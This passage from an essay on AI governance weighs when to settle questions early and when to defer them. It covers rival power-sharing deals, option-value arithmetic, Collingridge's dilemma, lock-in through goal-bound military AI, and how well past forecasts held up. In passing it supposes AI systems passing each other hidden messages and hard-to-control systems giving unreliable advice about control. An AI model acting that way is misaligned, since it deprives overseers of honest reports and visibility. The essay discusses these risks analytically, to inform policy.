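The decline may not be so smooth, however. The last 10% might be tasks that everything else depends on, such as deciding which system to scale up. The few people able to do them could then stop the company's research altogether, so their influence might grow for a while before it disappeared. Engineers whose work is easier to automate would lose their influence sooner. The chance to make a demand that needs the support of hundreds of staff would therefore close earlier than the chance to make one that needs only a few senior scientists.

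While employees can still bargain, they could ask for written protection for colleagues who report dangers, or for independent checks that no model has a hidden loyalty to one person. But their bargaining power helps safety only if they use it for that, and they may not want to. In 2023, OpenAI employees used theirs to restore a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove, and many of them owned shares that would be worth more if the company grew quickly.

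### A bargain between rivals

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each side should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

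On average the two are worth the same, since 0.2 × 100% = 20%. A risk-neutral government, which cares only about the average, would have no preference between them. But for most people each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to let the value of a share x be its square root:

Guaranteed 20%: √0.2 ≈ 0.447

20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.20

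The guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. The weaker side would even accept a guaranteed 4%, because √0.04 is 0.20, the same value as the gamble. The stronger side's 80% chance of winning is worth 0.8 to it, the same as a guaranteed 64%, so it would give up as much as 36% to avoid the risk of ending with nothing. Any deal that guarantees the weaker side between 4% and 36% makes both better off.

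More generally, if the stronger side wins with probability p, it needs at least p² and the weaker side needs at least (1 − p)². This leaves 2p(1 − p) for them to bargain over, an amount that shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Most it would give up | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
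| 80% | 36% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the opportunity has therefore gone well before the race ends. Afterwards, the winner can keep everything, which is worth 1, or give away a fifth and keep a share worth √0.8, about 0.894. Sharing would then lower its payoff by 0.106 and bring it nothing in return, because it no longer risks losing. It might still share out of concern for the loser. With the same square-root values, a winner that cared half as much about the loser's welfare as about its own would give away exactly 20%. But the loser would have no agreement to invoke and would depend on the winner's generosity.

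The calculation also shows how the deal could fail before the race is over. Suppose one government puts its chance of winning at 80% and the other puts its own at 60%. The first then needs 64% and the second 36%, which together make 100% and leave nothing to bargain over. Governments in an arms race may well be this overconfident, and neither can easily check the other's estimate.

The square root is also only a guess at how governments value resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American cost-benefit guidelines that use a relative risk aversion of 1.4, compared with 0.5 for the square root, and the higher figure would make a guarantee even more attractive. But those guidelines describe how ordinary people value income. A leader who wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible may be close to risk-neutral, and a government afraid of domination may see little safety in a 20% share if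 its rival holds the other 80%.

Even a risk-neutral government might sign the deal if racing were dangerous. If the race had a 25% chance of destroying everything, a 20% chance of winning otherwise would be worth only 15% of the total on average, less than a guaranteed 20%. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that cooperation could help the world reach great abundance safely, so a smaller share might amount to more in absolute terms. A separate difficulty is that the deal would have to bind the winner.

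The case for such a bargain is good in principle, and strongest when the race is close and both sides know it. That is a reason to discuss the bargain early, though it gives little idea of how likely the two governments are to agree.

### Veil-of-ignorance rules

Constitutional theorists have long studied agreements that depend on people not knowing how they will be affected. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that self-interested people who could not agree on a single tax could still agree unanimously on a constitution, because a constitution governs many decisions over many years and nobody can be sure of being on the winning side each time. Someone choosing how large a majority should be needed to raise taxes has to consider that they may be outvoted on some tax increases and in the majority on others. Requiring a larger majority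 gives more protection against harmful decisions but makes every decision harder to reach, and people who are uncertain about their own future can agree on a balance between the two.

The term "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. Because the ignorance is imaginary, anyone can repeat this thought experiment at any time. Buchanan and Tullock relied on real uncertainty, which can end. Between the United States and China, for example, it would end once one of them had won.

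Adrian Vermeule, in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), studied rules that create such uncertainty on purpose. For example, under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise cannot be sure they will still be in office to receive it. The ban on laws that punish named individuals works similarly, because it makes legislators write general rules that might one day apply to their friends.

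Legislators could use the same technique for AI. A limit on how much of a country's computing power one company may control would probably meet less resistance if it took effect in 2030 than if it applied at once to a company everyone could name. But the delay helps only while it is unclear which company will lead, and a company might gain lasting power before the rule took effect. Legislators have no reason to wait before restricting attempts to seize control of a government, because almost everyone can agree on such restrictions today, when people don't yet know whom they would bind.

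### Openings that come later

Some opportunities improve with time. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht expects serious proposals on superintelligence to become politically viable only once human-level AI is in wide use. He expects that voters will then care much more about AI and governments will consider drastic measures, some prudent and some potentially disastrous. Leicht assumes that superintelligence will arrive years after human-level AI. If the gap were only a few months, legislatures might not have time to act.

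Watney wants draft laws ready for the next burst of policy change, which he thinks could follow a major cyberattack, a child safety crisis or clear evidence that a company's own AI systems are misaligned. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act and the Department of Homeland Security, and most of the current American biosecurity system dates from a short period after the anthrax letters that autumn. If nothing better is ready, he expects lawmakers to turn to symbolic measures, rules written by industry or whatever else is available. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise reports, as a common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI, that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it.

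Leicht disagrees about what to draft. He thinks specific policies for superintelligence written today will mostly turn out to be unsuitable, because nobody knows what the systems will be like or what governments will be able to do when they arrive. He would rather protect governments' ability to make good decisions by preparing for job losses, giving more countries access to advanced AI and keeping officials well informed. A government dealing with mass unemployment or a war may choose badly even if a good bill is ready. It may also face so many warnings at once that it cannot tell which ones matter.

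The two positions can be combined, because some laws depend on the details of future AI much more than others. Watney suggests an independent body to investigate AI accidents, modelled on the one that investigates plane crashes. Congress could settle most of that body's powers now, without knowing what the next systems will be like. Detailed rules for training a superintelligence, however, would probably be obsolete before anyone could use them.

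A finished draft gives its supporters an advantage, whether the proposal is good or bad. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and law enforcement agencies had wanted many of its powers for years. Watney also warns that when one party becomes too closely identified with an idea, the other may define itself against it. Supporters therefore have to build a bipartisan coalition before the crisis, which takes longer than writing a bill.

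Some proposals can't wait for a crisis. The event that finally makes governments willing to regulate AI may also show which country or company is ahead, and from then on the leader has less reason to share power. Supporters of a power-sharing agreement therefore have to seek it before the leader is clear, whereas a bill to create an accident investigator can be written now and held until a crisis.

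### Questions that reveal a closing window

Anyone who proposes to leave a problem for later can begin with these questions:

- Who has to agree to a solution, and do they already know whether they will gain or lose from it?
- Whose cooperation is necessary today but may not be in a few years, as with researchers whose work AI is taking over?
- Is anyone writing a first rule on the subject now, and would it be better to improve that rule, delay it or let it fail?
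- When will voters or boards choose the people who will be in charge when the problem arrives?
- Are governments or companies starting to depend on the thing that the rule would restrict?
- Would a crisis make agreement easier, or would it show the strongest party that it no longer needs one?
- A year into an intelligence explosion that has gone badly, which agreement would people most wish they had signed in 2026?

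## Comparing the value of waiting with its cost

When an opportunity may close, people still have to decide how much risk of losing it to accept in return for better advice. Economists have studied a version of this choice since the 1970s, when they asked whether to let developers build on wild land.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that someone who may learn more later should be slower to do anything irreversible than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The argument applies only when the outcome is uncertain, nobody can reverse the choice, and waiting offers a chance to learn something.

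Suppose a government could clear a forest for farmland. From next year the farmland would be worth 60. The forest would be worth 100 if it contained plants useful in medicine and nothing if it didn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Farming would also bring in 15 this year, while the forest would bring in nothing. Clearing the forest now is therefore worth 75, and preserving it for good is worth 50 on average. A conventional analysis, which compares only these two figures, would favour clearing.

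But botanists will finish surveying the forest by next year. If the government waits for them, it can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 100, and otherwise clear it for a gain of 60. Waiting is worth 80 on average, so the government should wait. This conclusion doesn't assume that the government dislikes risk, because it compares only averages.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If D is the later value of developing the land and P the later value of preserving it, learning before choosing is worth

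E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where E is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. In the example this is 80 − 60 = 20. It is never negative, because people who know the outcome can still make the choice they would have made in ignorance. It is zero if nothing they might learn would change their choice. The government should clear the forest this year only if the first year of farming brings in more than 20.

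Economists have used "option value" both for this 20 and for the 5 by which waiting beats clearing now. Fisher treated the two as equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separated the value of learning from the net value of waiting. Learning can be very valuable even when waiting is a mistake. If the first year of farming brought in 25, the survey would still be worth 20, but clearing now would be worth 85, more than waiting.

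The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, warns against counting the value of learning as a separate benefit. A government that has compared 80 with 75 has already included it. The few attempts to measure the value of learning have given very different results. In Costa Rica, it justified preserving somewhat more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people implicitly wanted compensation for deciding at once instead of a year later with more information. That compensation came to over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

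The result always holds for all-or-nothing choices like the forest, but it can fail when the choice is how much to do, as with a cap on the size of AI training runs. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, though not when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

### A choice between two rules

In the forest example, waiting keeps the choice open for certain. Decisions about AI rarely come with that guarantee.

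Suppose several allied governments must decide who will build their most powerful AI. Rule A gives the work to one joint project. Rule B leaves it to separate national projects that can monitor each other. If AI proves hard to control, the joint project is much better, because nobody has to race. If AI proves easy to control, the main danger is that whoever runs a single project will gain too much power, so separate projects are better. The governments think the two cases are equally likely, and whichever rule they adopt will be very hard to change.

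| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: joint project | 100 | −50 | 25 |
| Rule B: separate projects | −50 | 60 | 5 |

If they have to choose today, they should choose A, which is worth 25.

The governments could also wait for AI advisers that will be right 80% of the time about whether AI is hard or easy to control. When the advisers report that it is hard, the governments adopt A, which yields an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70. When the advisers report that it is easy, the governments adopt B, which yields an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−50) = 38. The two reports are equally likely, so choosing with advice is worth 54 on average.

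While they wait, however, one company may get so far ahead that it can ignore whatever the governments decide. That outcome is worth −40. If the chance that the choice stays open is q, waiting is worth

54q − 40(1 − q) = 94q − 40

This exceeds 25 only if q is above about 69%. The minimum chance falls to 54% if the advice is perfect and rises to 96% if it is right 60% of the time. If the advice is right less than about 58% of the time, the governments should adopt A whatever the advisers report, so they have no reason to wait for the advice.

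Average accuracy can also be misleading. Advisers who are always right when AI is easy to control, but right only 60% of the time when it is hard, still average 80%. A choice made with their help is worth 50 instead of 54, because the mistakes happen when they do the most harm. This pattern is plausible because the advisers would be AI systems, and systems that are hard to control may give unreliable advice about control.

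Now suppose q is 50%. Waiting is worth only 7, and even perfect advice would raise it only to 20, so the governments should adopt A at once unless they can do something to keep the choice open. They might sign an interim agreement that pools some research and limits the largest training runs for a few years. If the delay to useful AI costs 10, and the agreement raises q to 90%, the plan is worth

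0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × (−40) − 10 = 34.6

This is better than choosing now and much better than simply waiting. But at a cost of 10, the agreement beats choosing now only if it raises q above about 80%.

Governments have signed temporary agreements before. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with "interim agreements", started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join.

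The figures in the example are invented, and real governments would argue over every one of them. The example is still useful because it shows that, in this case, q matters more than the quality of the advice. People who favour deferral tend to say much more about the advice.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting usually gives people more knowledge but fewer options. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee which changes it will need. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car, which in 1908 thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

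The governments in the example would face the same dilemma if the advisers improved each year while q fell:

| Years of waiting | Advice is right | Choice is still open | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no advice yet | 100% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 24.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 39.9 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 29.6 |
| 4 | 95% | 40% | 5.4 |

On these figures they should wait two years and then choose, even though the advice will still be improving. Someone who looked only one year ahead would wrongly conclude that waiting is pointless. It would also be a mistake to keep waiting for as long as the advice improves. *Which questions can't we punt?* points out that even deep into an intelligence explosion, waiting longer will bring more and better AI work. Since better advice will always be on the way, the decision to stop waiting has to be based on the falling chance of being able to use it.

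Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. Being able to correct a rule is a good reason to adopt it sooner. In the two-rule example, suppose the governments could repeal a failed rule early enough to halve the loss, from −50 to −25. Adopting A today would then be worth 37.5, and waiting would be better only if q were above 78%.

AI might weaken the dilemma, because Collingridge assumed that people learn what a technology does mostly by watching it spread. If AI could forecast the effects of a new product before anyone came to depend on it, people would know those effects while the product was still easy to change. But AI also speeds up the spread of new products, so the period in which they are easy to change may shrink.

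### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The calculation so far assumes that the governments have listed every case that matters, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues is impossible. Most of the technologies that an intelligence explosion produces may be ones nobody has imagined, and conceptual discoveries are even harder to predict. A better theory of consciousness or ethics could overturn how people think about the other grand challenges.

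David Kreps found a way to reason about flexibility without such a list. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), he considered people who choose a menu today and a dish from it later. He assumed that they never prefer a menu to a longer one that includes everything on it. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of the same menu brings none either. He proved that such people behave as if they had a set of possible future tastes and judged each menu by the best dish it offers for each taste:

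Value of a menu = sum, over all future tastes s, of the highest U(b, s) among the dishes b on the menu

Here U(b, s) is how much they would value dish b if they turned out to have taste s. They don't have to be able to describe any of these tastes. Someone who pays a little more for a longer menu can have consistent preferences without knowing which tastes they might turn out to have. Kreps later applied the same idea to contingencies that people cannot foresee.

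Governments can likewise have good reason to keep a choice open when they can't say what they expect to learn. But they can't use Kreps's theorem to work out how much they should give up to do so, because what they are willing to give up only shows how much they already value flexibility.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when people discover a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative odds. If the governments discover a third case and give it a 10% chance, the original two fall from 50% each to 45% each. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If the governments learned that AI systems can pass each other hidden messages, which nobody had considered, they would have a new case to worry about, but they should also think it more likely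 that AI is hard to control. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, people can't rely on a fixed allowance for surprises to keep their present estimates intact.

How a surprise affects the choice between waiting and acting depends on what kind of surprise it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unforeseen problem that would produce an outcome worth −200.

| When the problem strikes | Chance of staying open that waiting needs |
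|---|---|
| Whatever the governments do | 69% |
| Whatever they do, unless waiting reveals it and they adopt neither rule, for a result worth 0 | 56% |
| Only if they have no rule in place | 96% |

In the top row, a planner can ignore the unknown problem because it makes every course worse by the same amount. People sometimes assume that unknown possibilities always cancel out like this, but real surprises may not be so evenly spread. The 10% is also a guess with no evidence behind it.

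One kind of surprise is sometimes more likely than another. A rule about which beings deserve legal protection depends on a theory of consciousness, so a conceptual discovery could easily show that the rule was wrong. That favours waiting, or at least making a rule that can be changed. A new weapon does the most harm where governments have no way to respond, which favours setting up even a crude arrangement early.

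### How AI could make mistakes permanent

People have always been able to escape bad rules eventually, because rulers die, their successors think differently, and rivals overtake them. AI could largely prevent these changes.

The most detailed account of how is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can.) They define lock-in by how much uncertainty remains. A feature of society is locked in at a certain time if people could not have been sure before then how it would turn out in the long run, and if far fewer outcomes are realistic afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, summarises how a dominant government could lock in a constitution:

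1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI control of the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and turn to the AI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

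MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military AI was bound by it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country might make a binding commitment on its own, for example by making its retaliation against certain attacks automatic and irrevocable. Such arrangements could stay in force even after everyone who made them wanted them to end.

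Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government sure of ten years in power uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure forty more. Suppose the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10%, the government's chance of lasting twenty periods would be only 12%. A temporary advantage can therefore become permanent, but only if rulers keep reducing the danger to themselves faster than new dangers appear.

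It is uncertain whether governments could use AI to make their rule permanent. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Governments would also need to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. But even if AI only let a bad government survive for a century instead of a decade, that would be disastrous enough to justify being careful.

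MacAskill proposes making important commitments explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless legislators renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Calendar years may be a poor measure, however. If technology advances ten times faster than before, a 20-year law will span as much change as used to take two centuries. He suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have carried out a certain amount of computation.

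Someone still has to enforce the temporary rules and make sure they end. Robin Hanson raises this difficulty in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias. On his reading, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Such a power could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. This objection is serious for a worldwide ban with a single enforcer. It is weaker against an interim agreement like the one in the example, which the members enforce on each other and which lapses if they do nothing.

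### When doing nothing is irreversible

Irreversible mistakes seem to be a strong reason to wait. In the two-rule example, if lock-in lowers the payoff from adopting the wrong rule from −50 to −100, the average payoff from adopting A today falls to zero. Waiting is then better whenever q is above 48%, instead of 69%.

But lock-in can also make a missed opportunity permanent. If it doubles the loss from letting the choice close as well, from −40 to −80, the governments again need a chance of about 65%, almost as high as at the start. The warning that a bad rule could last forever is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how long a harmful lack of rules would last.

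Climate policy requires the same comparison. Money spent on power stations and sea walls cannot be recovered, which favours waiting for better science. But warming is also irreversible and continues while governments wait, which favours acting sooner. The OECD concludes that an analysis has to include both effects, and that learning is valuable even when the probabilities are unknown, because people may learn those probabilities.

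Arrow and Fisher's argument works neatly because it is obvious which choice preserves the forest, but with AI it is often unclear which choice keeps options open. If a legislature puts off deciding whom police and military robots must obey until it understands the technology better, the ministry that buys the robots will meanwhile give them some chain of command. If that chain makes them loyal to one leader, the legislature may never get its choice back. To keep the question open, it has to decide now to forbid such loyalties.

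Lock-in also preserves good rules. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, if the United States leads the world into superintelligence and builds liberal principles into institutions that AI then enforces. The prospect of lock-in is a reason to adopt a principle early when people are already confident about it, and to wait when they expect to change their minds.

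### Who will be choosing later

The value of leaving a choice open depends on who will make it. In the example so far, the governments that take the advice in a few years are assumed to want the same things as those that decided to wait.

This objection comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people argue that we should keep humanity going even if we don't know whether its future will be good, because later generations will know more and could still decide to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that in the worst futures the people in charge would have neither the wish nor the ability to stop. If they had both, things would probably not have gone so badly. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make the same point about whether to settle space in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Most of the harm they fear would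 come from indifferent or malicious rulers, who would choose worse than people could today, so leaving the decision to the future would help least in the worst futures.

The point applies to deferral in general, and it can have a large effect. Return to the interim agreement, worth 34.6. Suppose that if the choice stays open, there is a chance w that it will have passed to people who use it for themselves, with a result worth −50 to everyone else. The agreement is then worth

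34.6 − 0.9 × 104w = 34.6 − 93.6w

where 104 is the difference between a well-made choice, worth 54, and a selfish one, worth −50. If rule A would bind these people, adopting it today is still worth 25, and the agreement is better only while w is below about 10%. If they would simply tear rule A up, adopting it today is worth only 25 − 75w, and the agreement stays ahead until w reaches about 52%.

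So the fear of worse successors is a good reason to settle a question early only if the settlement would hold against them. A constitutional limit backed by independent courts and an army that obeys them might hold, but a treaty that depends on the good faith of whoever is in power would not. A more direct response is to make it less likely that such people take over. Reducing w from 20% to 5% raises the value of the interim agreement from 15.9 to 29.9, and would have a similar effect on every other question left open.

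Lukas Gloor, who has made the objection at length, doesn't think it removes all option value. Even thoughtful successors would still have some serious risks to reduce, and they might discover considerations that change which outcomes people should fear most. He objects to assuming that careful and decent people are certain to inherit the option.

Almost anyone could also use this objection to justify locking in their own values. Nearly every generation has worried that the next would have worse values, and rulers who want to entrench themselves can always claim to be protecting the future from someone worse. MacAskill notes that a liberal who fears fascism and a fascist who fears liberalism can both think it morally reckless not to lock in their values. He also suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without their elders' convictions. Since present decision-makers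 might also choose badly, they should use what limited power they have to bind the future for preventing any one group from taking control, and be much more hesitant about imposing their own view of how people should live.

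## How well past forecasts, plans and early rules held up

Whether to settle a question now depends partly on how much people can foresee. Governments should leave more questions open if early rules mostly rest on bad guesses, but waiting wastes time if people usually see the main dangers coming. Researchers have scored old forecasts and compared preparedness plans with what happened in a real pandemic, and several early technology rules are now old enough to judge.

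### Forecasts thirty years ahead

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a test of how well people predict technology decades in advance. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he vaguely remembered that people called them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for their stories rather than for lucky predictions.

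Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (prescient, with no existing trend to support it). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding 69 ambiguous ones. The "difficult" column includes only predictions rated 4 or 5.

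| | Right | Wrong | Share right | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy and culture | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky concludes that Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke were mediocre as a group but far from clueless.

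All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do (51% right overall) than how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). Asimov's figures rest on only 52 predictions, but the other two show the same pattern. Most of the decisions in an intelligence explosion would depend on the second kind of prediction.

A forecaster's hit rate also depends heavily on who scores the predictions. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil say 86% of his were right, but Dan Luu, a programmer who checked the list behind that figure, put it at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, which found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and that 52% of those for 2019 were flatly false. Luu also scored other well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia. Michio Kaku got 3% right and Patrick Dixon 10%, and many of the rest had been too vague to score. The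 more accurate predictors Luu found knew one field deeply and studied their own mistakes, though he says he picked them from memory.

Most of these people were also overconfident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, a celebrated work of professional futurism, got about 45% of its forecasts right, but Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who reviewed its record, reads it as claiming 90% to 95% confidence. A government that based ten policies on ten of its forecasts would have seen five or six fail when it expected at most one to.

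### Forecasts of AI

Modern forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because people state probabilities and organisers fix the scoring rules before anyone knows the answer. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

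Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

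These four measures track much the same thing, so they count as fewer than four independent mistakes. But an earlier series of forecasting contests, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

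The 2022 forecasters expected too little from software, but they expected too much from climate technologies that require someone to finance and build industrial plants. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median specialist expected 600,000. The real figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

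Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend formula. People who had forecast the near future accurately did not hold distinctive views on the long-term risks, so short-term accuracy gives little help in deciding whose warnings to believe.

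Extending a trend can also produce badly wrong forecasts. Kurzweil expected lifespans to grow at an accelerating rate, but Luu points out that the growth was already roughly linear or slowing when Kurzweil wrote. Forecasters can also wrongly expect a trend to end. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that makes an industry more than nine times larger in ten years. Planners need to ask what is driving a trend and whether that driver is about to run out, which specialists often know before others do.

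Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with results at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also close on most other technical tests, but they expected 62% on a set of hacking challenges where AI reached 82%.

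The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The respondents were mostly junior people from the AI field who already expected rapid progress, yet they still underestimated revenue. Because they also overestimated public concern, plans to act when voters demand it may need to allow for a longer wait than the technology alone would suggest.

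Progress in 2026 was harder to anticipate. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test in which an AI agent has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, and how to reach it, without instructions. Humans could solve every game, but in March the leading AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September, Greg Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. By November a later version had reached about 70% without that kind of help and 100% with it. Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% result in *ARC Prize 2026*.

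Anyone forecasting the score in March would have needed to know which setup counted, because the choice of setup made a 37-point difference in September. A law that refers to a test score would also need to specify the setup.

Other forecasts went out of date almost as fast. In August and September 2025, an expert panel considered whether AI would soon help solve one of the great open problems of mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records that several doubters pointed to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems. A year later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% on that tier. In spring 2026, the same panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's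 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed.

All these tests have checkable answers, so the forecasting errors are weak evidence about AI advice on treaties. But they are a reason for people planning slow preparations not to rely on the median forecast of AI's technical abilities. If that forecast is two years too late, as it easily could be, a treaty timed to be ready just when it is needed will be two years late.

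### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on the state of their health systems. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both then suffered more deaths per head than most other rich countries.

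Researchers soon compared the scores with death rates. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between either score and deaths or how quickly countries detected the disease. The Joint External Evaluation is a review of national capacities organised by the World Health Organization. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for rich countries, and *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that the index failed most published tests. In several of them, countries rated as better prepared appeared to have done worse.

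Later analyses were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates. A correlation of that size accounts for about 30% of the variation in death rates, and the sample was a small group of broadly similar countries.

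Well-prepared countries count their dead more completely and tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for both. Among countries of similar income, each extra 10% on the preparedness index was associated with 3% more reported deaths after 300 days, a difference that could easily be chance. Adjusting for missing deaths changed the figure to 7% fewer deaths, and adjusting for age as well changed it to about 10% fewer, with a plausible range from no difference to 19% fewer. After 100 days, the reduction was larger, at about 16%.

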